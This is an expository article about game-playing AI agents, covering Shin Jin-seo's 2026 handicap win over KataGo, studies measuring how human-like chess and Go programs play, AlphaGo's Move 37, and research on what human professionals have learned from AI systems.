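The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, plus a final allowance of 30 seconds a move. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not compute while Shin was thinking, which gave it at most 48 minutes in a game of 290 moves. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020, according to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, a machine-written news brief. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the handicap and the extra time were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

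| Game | Date | Winner | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 17 | KataGo | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 2 | July 19 | Shin | 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | July 21 | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 |

*이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) presented the first game as another failure by the best human player to beat AI. KataGo surprised Shin with an early move (천, 2026, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*), and he lost despite the handicap.

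For the second game, Shin planned to leave KataGo less room to catch up. According to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), he opened with the "flying knife", a long, complicated corner sequence that players have analysed in depth. If both sides know the best moves, the sequence settles much of the board without changing who is ahead.

This helps the player with the lead because it leaves KataGo fewer moves in which to catch up. To make up 17 points in a 290-move game, KataGo has to gain an average of about 0.12 points with each of its 145 moves. If it gains nothing in the first 50 moves of the game, it needs about 0.14 points with each of its remaining 120. The real benefit is probably larger, because people make their worst mistakes in complicated positions, and a settled corner leaves fewer of those.

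The plan worked in the opening, but KataGo recovered in the middle game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing. He then calculated the endgame accurately enough to win by 4.5 points. He was the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, though, as 천 (2026) notes in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, he played with a two-stone handicap.

Shin avoided fights again in the third game. KataGo played a different opening, but both sides mostly built territory until Shin attacked at move 80. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that he built a large position from the top of the board to the centre, turned it into territory and then played safely to the end.

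Shin, the world's best player, won 2–1 with a two-stone start and much more time, but several headlines left out the handicap. One was PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. The article also gives July 21 as the date when Shin became the first human to defeat KataGo, but he had won a game two days earlier, and the amateur in Choi's report had beaten KataGo years before. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) mentions the two stones in the text but not in the headline.

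### What the series measured

A top professional would probably lose nearly every even game to KataGo, but those losses would show only that the gap is large. A handicap that makes the games close gives a better estimate of its size. Measured this way, the gap between KataGo and Shin seems to have been about two stones.

Three games are too few to measure the margin much more exactly than that. If Shin had only a 25% chance of winning each game, he would still win at least two of the three about 16% of the time. Observers had expected him to do badly. According to the newspaper Chosun Ilbo, cited by 观察者网, KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals, so two stones may be too few for most other professionals.

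Live in the Future's blog post *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* subtracts each winning margin from an 18-point start to estimate how far KataGo outplayed Shin. The estimates are more than 18 points in the first game, 13.5 in the second and about 7 in the third. The post concludes that the gap depends on style and shrinks when the human avoids fights. That is plausible and fits Shin's own account, but the scores are weak evidence for it, because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points for safety and the change from game to game could be chance. The post says a proper test would take about 30 games.

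KataGo may also be worse at handicap games than at even ones. It learned mainly from games against itself, and its search assumes that the opponent will find good replies. Even when it is behind, its search therefore does little to favor a slightly inferior move that a human would probably answer wrongly. Shin said after the match that KataGo would not gamble even when it was losing. In chess, developers have trained versions of the program Leela to play without one of their pieces. These set traps and have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting a knight down. A similar Go program might have beaten Shin without being any stronger in an even game.

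Reports gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game. Estimates like this normally come from a program that assumes equally strong play on both sides. Shin had about the same advantage in the first game and lost, so the 99% was not a realistic forecast for a human playing KataGo.

### How far the best programs are from perfect play

Before programs overtook them, Go professionals often guessed that they would need a handicap of about three stones against a perfect player. The series against Shin doesn't test this guess, because it measures how far a human is from KataGo, not from a perfect player.

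Results in earlier handicap games were mixed. Ke Jie took two stones against Tencent's program Fine Art in January 2018 and lost. In December 2019, Lee Sedol played three games against the Korean program HanDol. He won the first with two stones (The Korea Times, 2019), then lost the second on even terms and the third with two stones again. DeepMind said in 2017 that AlphaGo Master could give three stones to the version that had beaten Lee.

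The last of these is hard to reconcile with Shin's result. KataGo is probably at least as strong as Master, so if handicaps added up, it should be able to give more than three stones to a player of Lee's strength in 2016. Shin may be much better than Lee was then, having trained with KataGo for years, and he had favourable time limits. Handicaps between programs may also exaggerate the difference, because a new version can be especially good at exploiting the mistakes of an older one. DeepMind's researchers warned at the time against applying the three stones to human opponents.

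Perfect play in Go is known only for small boards. Erik van der Werf's program solved the 5 by 5 board in 2002. Black starts in the centre and takes the whole board, winning by 25 points. On a 7 by 7 board, long analysis by strong players and programs points to a 9-point win for Black, and on 9 by 9 the best estimate is 7 points. These results don't follow a pattern that would give the answer for 19 by 19, where programs estimate Black's advantage at around 7 points. KataGo's losses to an amateur show that it can make enormous mistakes in some positions, however accurate it is on average.

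Chess programs may be closer to perfection, at least from the usual starting position. AlphaZero and Stockfish drew 839 of their 1,000 games in the longer match, and later programs draw so often that organisers make them start from unbalanced openings. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. But a game can also end in a draw because a program failed to exploit its opponent's mistake. Computers have solved every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and in one of them the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate. No human could find that win, and a program without the stored solution would be very unlikely to.

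For games with hidden information, the natural measure is exploitability, or how much more the best possible opponent could win against a strategy than against perfect play. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta computed a strategy for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The best possible opponent would gain less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand against it, too little for anyone to detect in a lifetime of play. Stratego is far too large for this calculation. Ataraxos's one loss to Niemeijer isn't enough to estimate its exploitability either, since even a perfect player would sometimes lose to a lucky guess.

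## How the agents' play differs from human play

A rating measures how often a player wins, but two players with the same rating can choose different moves in most positions. Accounts of the agents' style usually rest on a few moves that became famous because they were unusual, so a fair comparison has to include ordinary moves too.

### Measuring how human a program's moves are

The standard measure of how closely a program's play matches human play is *move-matching accuracy*. This is the percentage of positions from human games in which the program picks the move that the person played. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) notes that other habits, such as how long people think and when they resign, need separate measures.

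McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested chess programs on human games from the website Lichess. They sorted players into nine groups by rating, from 1100 to 1900, and collected about 500,000 positions for each group. They left out each side's first five moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

They tested Stockfish at different search depths and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, at different stages of its training. They also built Maia, a set of nine AlphaZero-type networks, each trained to predict the moves in 12 million games by players of one rating level. The table gives each program's best result across the nine rating groups.

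| Program | Version | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Depth 1 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish | Depth 5 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish | Depth 15 | 41.1% |
| Leela | Early in training | 26.3% |
| Leela | Strongest version tested | 46.0% |
| Maia | Trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% |
| Maia | Trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% |

Chess websites often make Stockfish beatable by limiting its search depth, but this doesn't make it play like a weak human. The strongest versions of Stockfish predicted human players' moves better than weaker versions did at almost every skill level, including fairly low ones.

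Later models have improved on Maia slowly. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that covers all skill levels. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several models, including its own Maia-3, on 884,049 positions from fast online games. Maia matched 51.6% of the players' moves, Maia-2 52.0% and Maia-3 57.1%, the best result so far.

No program can predict every human move, because people choose different moves in the same position. Suppose that in some position 50% of players choose move A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. The best predictor always predicts A and is right half the time. Two players picked at random agree less often, in 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of cases. A program can therefore match people more often than they match each other, and Leela's 46% match rate does not by itself show that its play is inhuman.

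The measure can also miss a style that people would recognise, so even a small gap in accuracy may reflect a distinctive way of playing. *Matilda* (2026) describes earlier work in which a program identified players from their games with high accuracy. Yet adapting Maia to one person improved its move prediction by only four or five percentage points, and this required at least 5,000 of that person's games. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), a similar adaptation of Maia-2 gained only 0.5% on average.

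For a single move, the probability that a model of human play assigns to it is more useful than whether it matches the model's top choice. *UniMaia* (2026) reports both how often a model's top choice matches the human move and how much probability the model assigned to that move. The best-known figure about AlphaGo's style is the second kind of measure.

### Move 37

In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" at Move 37, placing a stone diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Go players learn to play this move on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which lets the opponent take more territory along the edge in exchange for influence in the centre.

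In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, recalls that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Lee took more than 12 minutes to play his next move.

DeepMind's engineers estimated that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance a human would have played the move. Dean (2026) explains in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the estimate came from the network that had learned to imitate strong players on an online server. The estimate is therefore a prediction about those players, and the network could easily be wrong about such rare events.

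People play moves with a probability of 1 in 10,000 more often than once in 10,000 moves, because a position can have many such moves. If a position has 250 legal moves and 200 of them each have that probability, a person will play one of those 200 moves 2% of the time. Most will be mistakes, but some will be brilliant. Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 figure for Lee's own Move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win.

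So the number measures how unexpected Move 37 was, but not how good it was. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) provides some evidence of its quality from an analysis by KataGo, which would have exchanged one pair of moves elsewhere and then played the same shoulder hit. This suggests that the move was good, though not that it won the game.

### Corner sequences and sacrificed pawns

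Go players study *joseki*, sequences of moves in the corners that give both sides a fair result. People have refined them over centuries, and professionals generally treated the established ones as close to the best play.

AlphaGo Zero found several common joseki, the standard corner sequences of human Go, without seeing a human game. Silver and colleagues trace five that appeared in its self-play during the three-day training run, and track which corner sequence it played most. After 10 hours, this was a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it was a standard professional sequence that starts with an invasion of the corner, but the program later came to prefer a new variation. Human players have since studied and adopted some of its inventions.

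Chess players learn early to count material. A pawn is worth one point, and a lead of several pawns normally wins. Strong players do give up pawns or pieces, but usually for an attack they can calculate or a clear lead in development. In MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), Silver describes a game against Stockfish in which AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and offered a fifth. Stockfish's evaluation put it well ahead, but AlphaZero's value function rated AlphaZero's position as better because its pieces were so well placed.

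Silver calls AlphaZero's sacrifices of material for long-term pressure unthinkable by the norms of chess, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that many commentators thought it played in a more human style than earlier programs. Both descriptions can be right. Sacrificing material this way is an old human idea, and AlphaZero took it further than most people would dare. Earlier programs were built around counting material, so AlphaZero looked human by comparison.

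### Libratus's overbets

Before 2017, good poker players usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, and occasionally one and a half times the pot. Libratus sometimes bet everything it had, which was many times the size of the pot. Noam Brown, one of its developers, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that professionals with the second-best possible hand spent five minutes deciding whether to call. Experts had ignored these "overbets" because they associated them with bad players.

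The bluffing example from the section on hidden information shows why overbets can work. Player A has either a certain winner or a certain loser, the pot is 1 chip, and A now bets s chips instead of 1. B is indifferent between calling and folding when a fraction s/(1 + 2s) of A's bets are bluffs. A is indifferent about bluffing when B calls with probability 1/(1 + s). With both at these frequencies, A earns an average of

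½ × [1 + s/(1 + s)]

| Bet, compared with the pot | Share of A's bets that are bluffs | How often B should call | A's average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 25% | 67% | 0.67 |
| Equal | 33% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 10 times | 48% | 9% | 0.95 |

A larger bet lets A bluff more often without B gaining anything by calling, so A wins more. The example leaves out the possibility that B holds an even better hand. In real poker, an overbet is a good idea only when that is unlikely and the player overbets with the right mixture of strong hands and bluffs. A weak player who bets everything at random meets neither condition. Libratus's opponents could not find a reliable response during the match, even though the organisers gave them a record of all its hands at the end of each day.

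### OpenAI Five and Ataraxos

Dota 2 professionals often spend the opening phase collecting gold and avoiding risky fights, whereas early versions of OpenAI Five forced large fights. Players can also pay gold for a "buyback", which revives a dead hero at once. Professionals tend to save this gold for late in the match, when waiting for a hero to return can lose them the game, but OpenAI Five would spend it early to keep up an attack.

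The agent's aggression early in matches may partly reflect how OpenAI trained it. Its rewards for gold, kills and buildings counted for less as the match went on, which could have encouraged it to fight early. It also became more patient with further training after its defeats in 2018. Its aggression therefore isn't good evidence that professionals play too cautiously.

Sokota and colleagues collected Stratego players' descriptions of how Ataraxos plays in a supplement to the first version of their paper. Players said it puts strong pieces near the front more often than people do, and its setups are harder to predict. It also puts its Flag in a back corner more often, a position people consider hard to defend. Only about two thirds of its setups surround the Flag with Bombs, which most attackers cannot remove.

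Ataraxos used some bluffs less often than people do but tried others that people consider far too risky. It saved its Scouts for late in the game and tended to accept an early draw rather than advance at a disadvantage. When it was behind, it stalled and harassed its opponent in ways that some players consider rude. Players also said it seemed uncannily lucky, with the right piece always in the right place.

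The developers gathered these impressions from people who knew they were describing a program, and most don't include figures. The play probably looks lucky because players notice when a gamble works, and good positioning makes more gambles work.

### Where the differences come from

AlphaGo Zero's reward depended only on whether it won, so the agent would choose a move with a 95% chance of winning, typically by one point, over a move with a 90% chance, typically by 20 points. This explains why Go programs that are ahead often play moves that seem to waste points. QZero's developers added their bonus for larger wins to discourage this. But people who are ahead also play safe, as Shin Jin-seo did in his last game against KataGo. The win-only reward also does little to explain Move 37, which came early, while the game was still open.

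The agents may also play differently because they did not inherit human conventions. The best evidence comes from networks of the same design that learned from different games. In Silver and colleagues' comparison, the network that learned from human games predicted professional moves better than the self-taught one. Monroe and colleagues used one design both for Maia-3, which predicts human moves, and in a new version of Leela, which gained over 100 Elo points from it. The same kind of network can learn to predict people or to beat them, depending on its training.

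An agent can also depart from convention after learning from people. AlphaGo had imitated human games before it played Move 37. The departure seems to have come from its later training and its search, which favoured winning moves whether or not people played them.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested how calculation affects Maia, which normally plays the move its network rates as most likely for a human. Adding a small search of ten simulations lowered its accuracy in predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. The network was the same, so the search made the moves less human. The effect depends on the kind of search, however. Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, uses a search designed for human-like play, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 55.7% to 55.9%.

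Training rewards the agents for the best average result and gives no extra weight to painful losses. This is a more exact version of the common claim that they play boldly because they feel no fear. The clearest evidence comes from *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. Meta's agent Diplodocus played a version without conversation. As Germany, it built fleets instead of armies, which left its border with France weakly defended. The expert Markus Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that most French players did not attack and that the plan worked very well.

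Zijlstra suspects that experienced players would improve their average results by copying the full opening, but he doesn't play it in full himself because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in. He knowingly chooses consistency over a better average, though one player's account can't show how common this attitude is.

There is less evidence about fatigue. Some of Ataraxos's games against Pim Niemeijer lasted more than 1,000 moves, and programs do not tire. But Niemeijer had time to rest between games, so accumulated tiredness is unlikely to explain much of the result. Fatigue would also explain human mistakes better than it would explain an unusual strategy.

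Randomness matters mainly in games with hidden information. Ataraxos makes random choices, which is consistent with players' reports that its pieces are hard to read. People struggle to randomise on purpose and fall into patterns. In Go and chess, the strongest agents normally play the move that their search visited most, so deliberate randomness does not explain Move 37 or AlphaZero's sacrifices.

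### Where agents and people agree

Much of the agents' play resembles human play, though their famous moves can make this easy to miss. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, and after three hours it chased captures greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours its games showed the basics of sound strategy. Within three days it was using most of the concepts in a Go textbook, including territory, influence and the rules of thumb for keeping groups of stones alive.

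The rates at which agents match human moves also suggest that self-play does not lead to a completely foreign way of playing. AlphaGo Zero's first network matched Go professionals' moves 49.0% of the time, and the larger one from the 40-day run matched them 51.3% of the time. Choosing at random among about 250 legal moves would match them 0.4% of the time. In chess, Leela learned only from its own games, yet its best rate of matching human moves rose from 26% to 46% as it grew stronger. If self-play led to a completely foreign style, these rates should have fallen with training, or at least stayed low.

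People and agents probably find many of the same moves because both are responding to the structure of the game. Some moves are better than others, and players discover them as they improve. KataGo was trained separately from AlphaGo and also chose Move 37, which fits this explanation.

Some of the agreement comes from positions with one obvious move, such as capturing a piece that has just taken one of yours. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every program matched people more often when one move was clearly best. The test positions also came from human games. In its own games, an agent might choose moves that lead to positions people rarely reach, where its play could differ more from theirs.

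Strong players can also differ considerably in style. In the same test positions, the strongest versions of Leela and Stockfish chose the same move only 47% of the time, about as often as Leela matched people. In many positions several moves are about equally good, so a player's choice can depend on how that player learned.

### Are such moves creative?

Lee Sedol had assumed that AlphaGo only calculated probabilities. Dean reports that Lee changed his mind after Move 37 and said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Silver agrees. He told MIT Technology Review that the move was outside what people had worked out over thousands of years, and that a system which learns everything for itself shows "almost the essence of creativity". He sees self-play as a long series of small discoveries, each building on earlier ones.

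Others think this gives the program too much credit. Dean largely agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "a very, very simple program", because it combined fairly standard methods at a very large scale. Artdaily's *What chess and Go AI told us about the limitations* argues that Move 37 came from exploring a huge but finite set of possibilities, without intuition or aesthetic judgement. A LessWrong forum post, *what was so great about move 37*, asks whether the move is less impressive given how much AlphaGo could search.

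Choosing from a finite set of moves does not by itself make a move uncreative. Lee's Move 78 came from the same finite set, and few people would deny that it was creative. AlphaGo also did not go through all the possibilities. Dean puts the number of positions in a full search of Go at roughly 10³⁶⁰, so the program had to use learned judgement to decide which few were worth examining.

Surprise is weak evidence of creativity. A program that moved at random would often play moves that a human had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing, and nobody would call it creative. AlphaGo's move 37 has a better claim because it was both unexpected and good.

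People who argue over whether AlphaGo's Move 37 was creative mostly agree on how AlphaGo works and how well it played, but disagree about what "creative" should mean. If a move only has to be new and valuable, Move 37 was creative, and so were AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences. If creativity also requires understanding, intention or a sense of beauty, a good move isn't enough to settle the question, because we can infer little from it about the process that produced it.

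Designers can also make beauty part of an agent's goal. In *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*, Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025) present a system that composes chess puzzles meant to be attractive, original and counter-intuitive, and they asked experts to review the results. Unlike AlphaGo, the system has an aesthetic goal, although people chose that goal.

Google concluded from the match that technology like AlphaGo's could find solutions in other fields that people would not see. AlphaGo's method depended on trying millions of ideas and learning reliably which ones worked. The method may produce useful surprises on other problems that allow this, whether or not those surprises count as creative. Silver cautioned in the same interview that the agents' results came from specialised domains and a massive amount of computing power, and that AI was still a long way from the flexibility of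 the human mind.

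## What people have learned from the agents

Go professionals now play some of the moves that shocked them in 2016. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Silver says AlphaGo's fifth-line shoulder hit has become part of Go knowledge. People can therefore gain some of an agent's advantage by studying its games, though how much depends on what the advantage consists of.

### Knowledge and calculation

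The *knowledge gap* is the knowledge that an agent's network represents and uses but no human player has. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) counts both new ideas and new ways of reasoning with familiar ones as part of this gap, and distinguishes them from raw computing power. A person can learn an idea from a few examples and use it in other positions, but could not learn to run 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, as AlphaGo Zero did.

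The chess endgame that takes 549 moves to win is a clear case of calculation, because the stored solution gives the right move in each position but no idea that a person could reuse. Move 37 is harder to classify. Schut and colleagues call it a prominent example of machine knowledge, but AlphaGo preferred the move only after searching. Training makes calculation and knowledge even harder to separate, because the network learns to imitate what the search found.

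Much of AlphaGo Zero's advantage over human players seems to come from calculation. Without search, its rating fell by more than 2,000 points, to well below that of top professionals. The network alone would probably lose to a top professional, who can also calculate. Someone who learned everything the network has learned would become stronger, but would probably still be far weaker than the full program.

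### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for the knowledge that people and the program share. Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author.

AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that tries to work out a human concept from one of these lists:

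g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. If the concept is the difference in the number of pawns, the researchers choose w and b so that g(z) comes as close as possible to the true difference in about 100,000 positions from human games. They then test the formula on 30,000 other positions. They do not change the network.

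A probe can succeed just because the concept is easy to detect from the board. McGrath and colleagues therefore also ran their probes on the raw board input and on an untrained network. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish's evaluation formula, which scores features like king safety and piece mobility. The team wrote another 116, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen.

The trained network encoded many of these concepts much more clearly than the untrained one, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The probes for many of them did poorly until about step 32,000 of a million, then improved quickly. AlphaZero's value estimates depended on material by step 2,000, but king safety, threats and mobility became important only around step 32,000. By step 128,000, its relative piece values were close to those in chess textbooks.

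Kramnik found a similar order when he studied games between versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen the other results. The version from training step 16,000 evaluated material poorly and lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. Later versions differed mainly in how well they evaluated attacks on the king.

Human players varied their first moves more over the centuries, however, while AlphaZero narrowed its choices as it trained. Between 1400 and 1800, most recorded games began with the same pawn move. Measured by entropy, the variety of first moves was equivalent to an even choice among 1.3 moves, and it rose to 3.7 by the end of the 20th century. AlphaZero started with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and narrowed them to the equivalent of about seven.

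The team also trained AlphaZero four times and compared its replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of over 85%, and the other two gave a different reply a probability of nearly 90% or more. Many experts consider the two replies equally good. An agent's strong preference can therefore be an accident of training, and a player who copied such a preference would not be learning a better move.

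Probes can show that a network contains some information, but not whether the network uses it. They also explained little about the later layers, where most of the patterns the team found had no clear meaning. As AlphaZero grew stronger, the probes became less accurate at recovering Stockfish's scores for threats from AlphaZero's activations, and the same happened with scores for material in the later layers. This could mean that AlphaZero had replaced the human formulas with something better, though the probes can't show what.

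### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the probes, then searched for concepts that people did not have. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps a player solve a task, and represented it as a list of weights, v, on the network's activations. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Whatever separated the two versions was probably something AlphaZero had learned late.
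2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. They looked for a v that gave the preferred line a higher score at every step, or a lower one if the plan was to avoid something. They also kept as many weights as possible at zero, to leave out irrelevant information.
3. They tested whether a weaker player could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
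4. They tested for novelty by trying to rebuild v from patterns in the network's activations, first on AlphaZero's games and then on grandmasters' games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better match. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The novelty test is indirect, because a concept missing from grandmasters' games may be one they know but avoid.

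Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and solved new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
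|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If studying had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, there would be eight or more rises among the ten changes about 5% of the time. The result is encouraging but could be luck, and Schut and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept.

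The study also had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answers tended to be strange, and looked harder for strange moves the second time. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players. A second group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have tested it. The researchers did make this comparison with the student networks, which learned more from positions illustrating a concept than from random ones.

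In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, so a few moves later White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, White would have been lost.

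In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to push a pawn in front of its own king, which players normally avoid. Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear what the two plans have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, so people may be able to learn from examples of an idea that nobody can put into words.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

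The evidence from Go covers far more people, but it comes from game records rather than an experiment. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

They measured the quality of each move by asking KataGo for its own choice in the same position:

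quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the human's gives 49%, the quality is 97. Novelty is 60 minus the number of the first move that made the game's sequence different from every earlier game in the database. A game that first differs at move 10 scores 50.

The average quality of human Go moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017. Novelty also rose. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points and new ones by about 1.1, so new moves went from being 0.6 points worse than ordinary ones on average to only about 0.1 points worse.

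Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains simply add up, 0.6 percentage points per move is worth roughly 18 percentage points against an opponent who has not improved. The band on the study's chart shows the uncertainty in the average, not the range of players. The writer Henrik Karlsson first read it as the range and concluded that the weakest professionals had overtaken the strongest players from before AI, but he later corrected this.

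The improvement could come from players memorising KataGo's moves, so Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the rest still rose.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had left all known sequences, yet quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
- They looked at replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's choices, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. These replies improved as well.
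- They added 600,000 moves from KataGo's games against itself to the database, as if they had been played before 2016. Human play after 2016 still looked about as novel as before.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences, but they are weaker evidence against the memorisation of smaller patterns. The whole board can be new while one corner contains a position the player has studied, and a memorised idea can lead to a good move that isn't KataGo's first choice. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, and leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

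Players may also have benefited from seeing the AI's reasoning process. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go after AlphaGo, suggests that this helps people, while watching an AI's moves may not help much.

### More uniform openings

Players have also become more alike in some ways. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied corner sequences in professional games from 2003 to 2021, defining each pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The four most common patterns made up 8–13% of the total before Leela, the first strong public program, appeared in February 2017, and as much as 37% afterward. One pattern that professionals had almost never played reached 18.7% alone.

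Choi and colleagues also added up the squares of all the patterns' shares, a standard measure of concentration. The sum rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. This is equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20, since n equally common patterns give a sum of 1/n.

The change was largest among the best players. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that the programs give a winning probability but no reasons, so a player needs great skill to work out why a move is good and how to follow it up. This is plausible, but the best players may also spend more time studying with AI.

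Games can become more novel in Shin and colleagues' sense even as their corners become more uniform. With 20 patterns for each of the four corners, there are 160,000 combinations, so a game can be new as a whole even if every corner is familiar.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a much smaller effect in 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024. He mainly measured the variety of the first two moves, which mostly decide which corner points the players take. This variety had reached its low point in 2012, before AlphaGo, and rose moderately when strong programs arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018 and soon slowed to its earlier pace, though players didn't necessarily return to their old openings. Moves 3 to 5 followed a similar pattern. AI seems to have changed how professionals play out a corner much more than where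 they play first.

Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that many players and fans find the new openings repetitive. It adds that professionals train with programs like KataGo every day and that Shin Jin-seo matches AI's choices over 37% of the time. That number means little by itself, since 40% of professional moves in Minkyu Shin and colleagues' data, which includes games from decades before AI, matched KataGo's choice. The two figures may also cover different parts of the game.

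### How much of the margin people have absorbed

People have probably learned the most about the opening, because the same corner positions recur and players can study them at home. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, which they can't prepare for in the same way.

Middle-game play also shows signs of change. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fights on a board depend on each other. KataGo predicts who will control each group of stones and each disputed area. The researchers placed a stone at random and checked which of these predictions changed together. They repeated this many times to calculate a single number for each position, called tension, which is high when one move can affect many parts of the board.

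Professional Go games since 2016 have more tension than those from 2000 to 2015, and the level is now close to that in games played by Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. Higher tension isn't better in itself, since beginners' games have even more, mostly from cramped local fights. Strong amateurs' games have less tension than weak amateurs' games, so a general rise in skill would not explain the increase among professionals.

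The increase in tension began around 2008. Cerioli and colleagues attribute it to learning from AI, noting that early search-based programs such as Crazy Stone were appearing then. But those programs played at amateur level, so professionals are unlikely to have learned much from them, and something else probably started the trend. The peak in tension between 2016 and 2019 does fit an influence from AlphaGo and its successors.

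The best Go programs are still much stronger than people. Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone handicap and far more thinking time to beat KataGo in 2026. No professional played a comparable series in 2016, so nobody can say how much of the original gap people have closed.

Cerioli and colleagues suggest that working memory limits how many unsettled fights a person can handle at once. They found that professionals' error rates in balanced positions rise steadily through the late middle game, while programs' error rates seem to stay low, but they did not measure anyone's memory. If they are right, a player could understand why a program leaves several fights open and still be unable to play that way.

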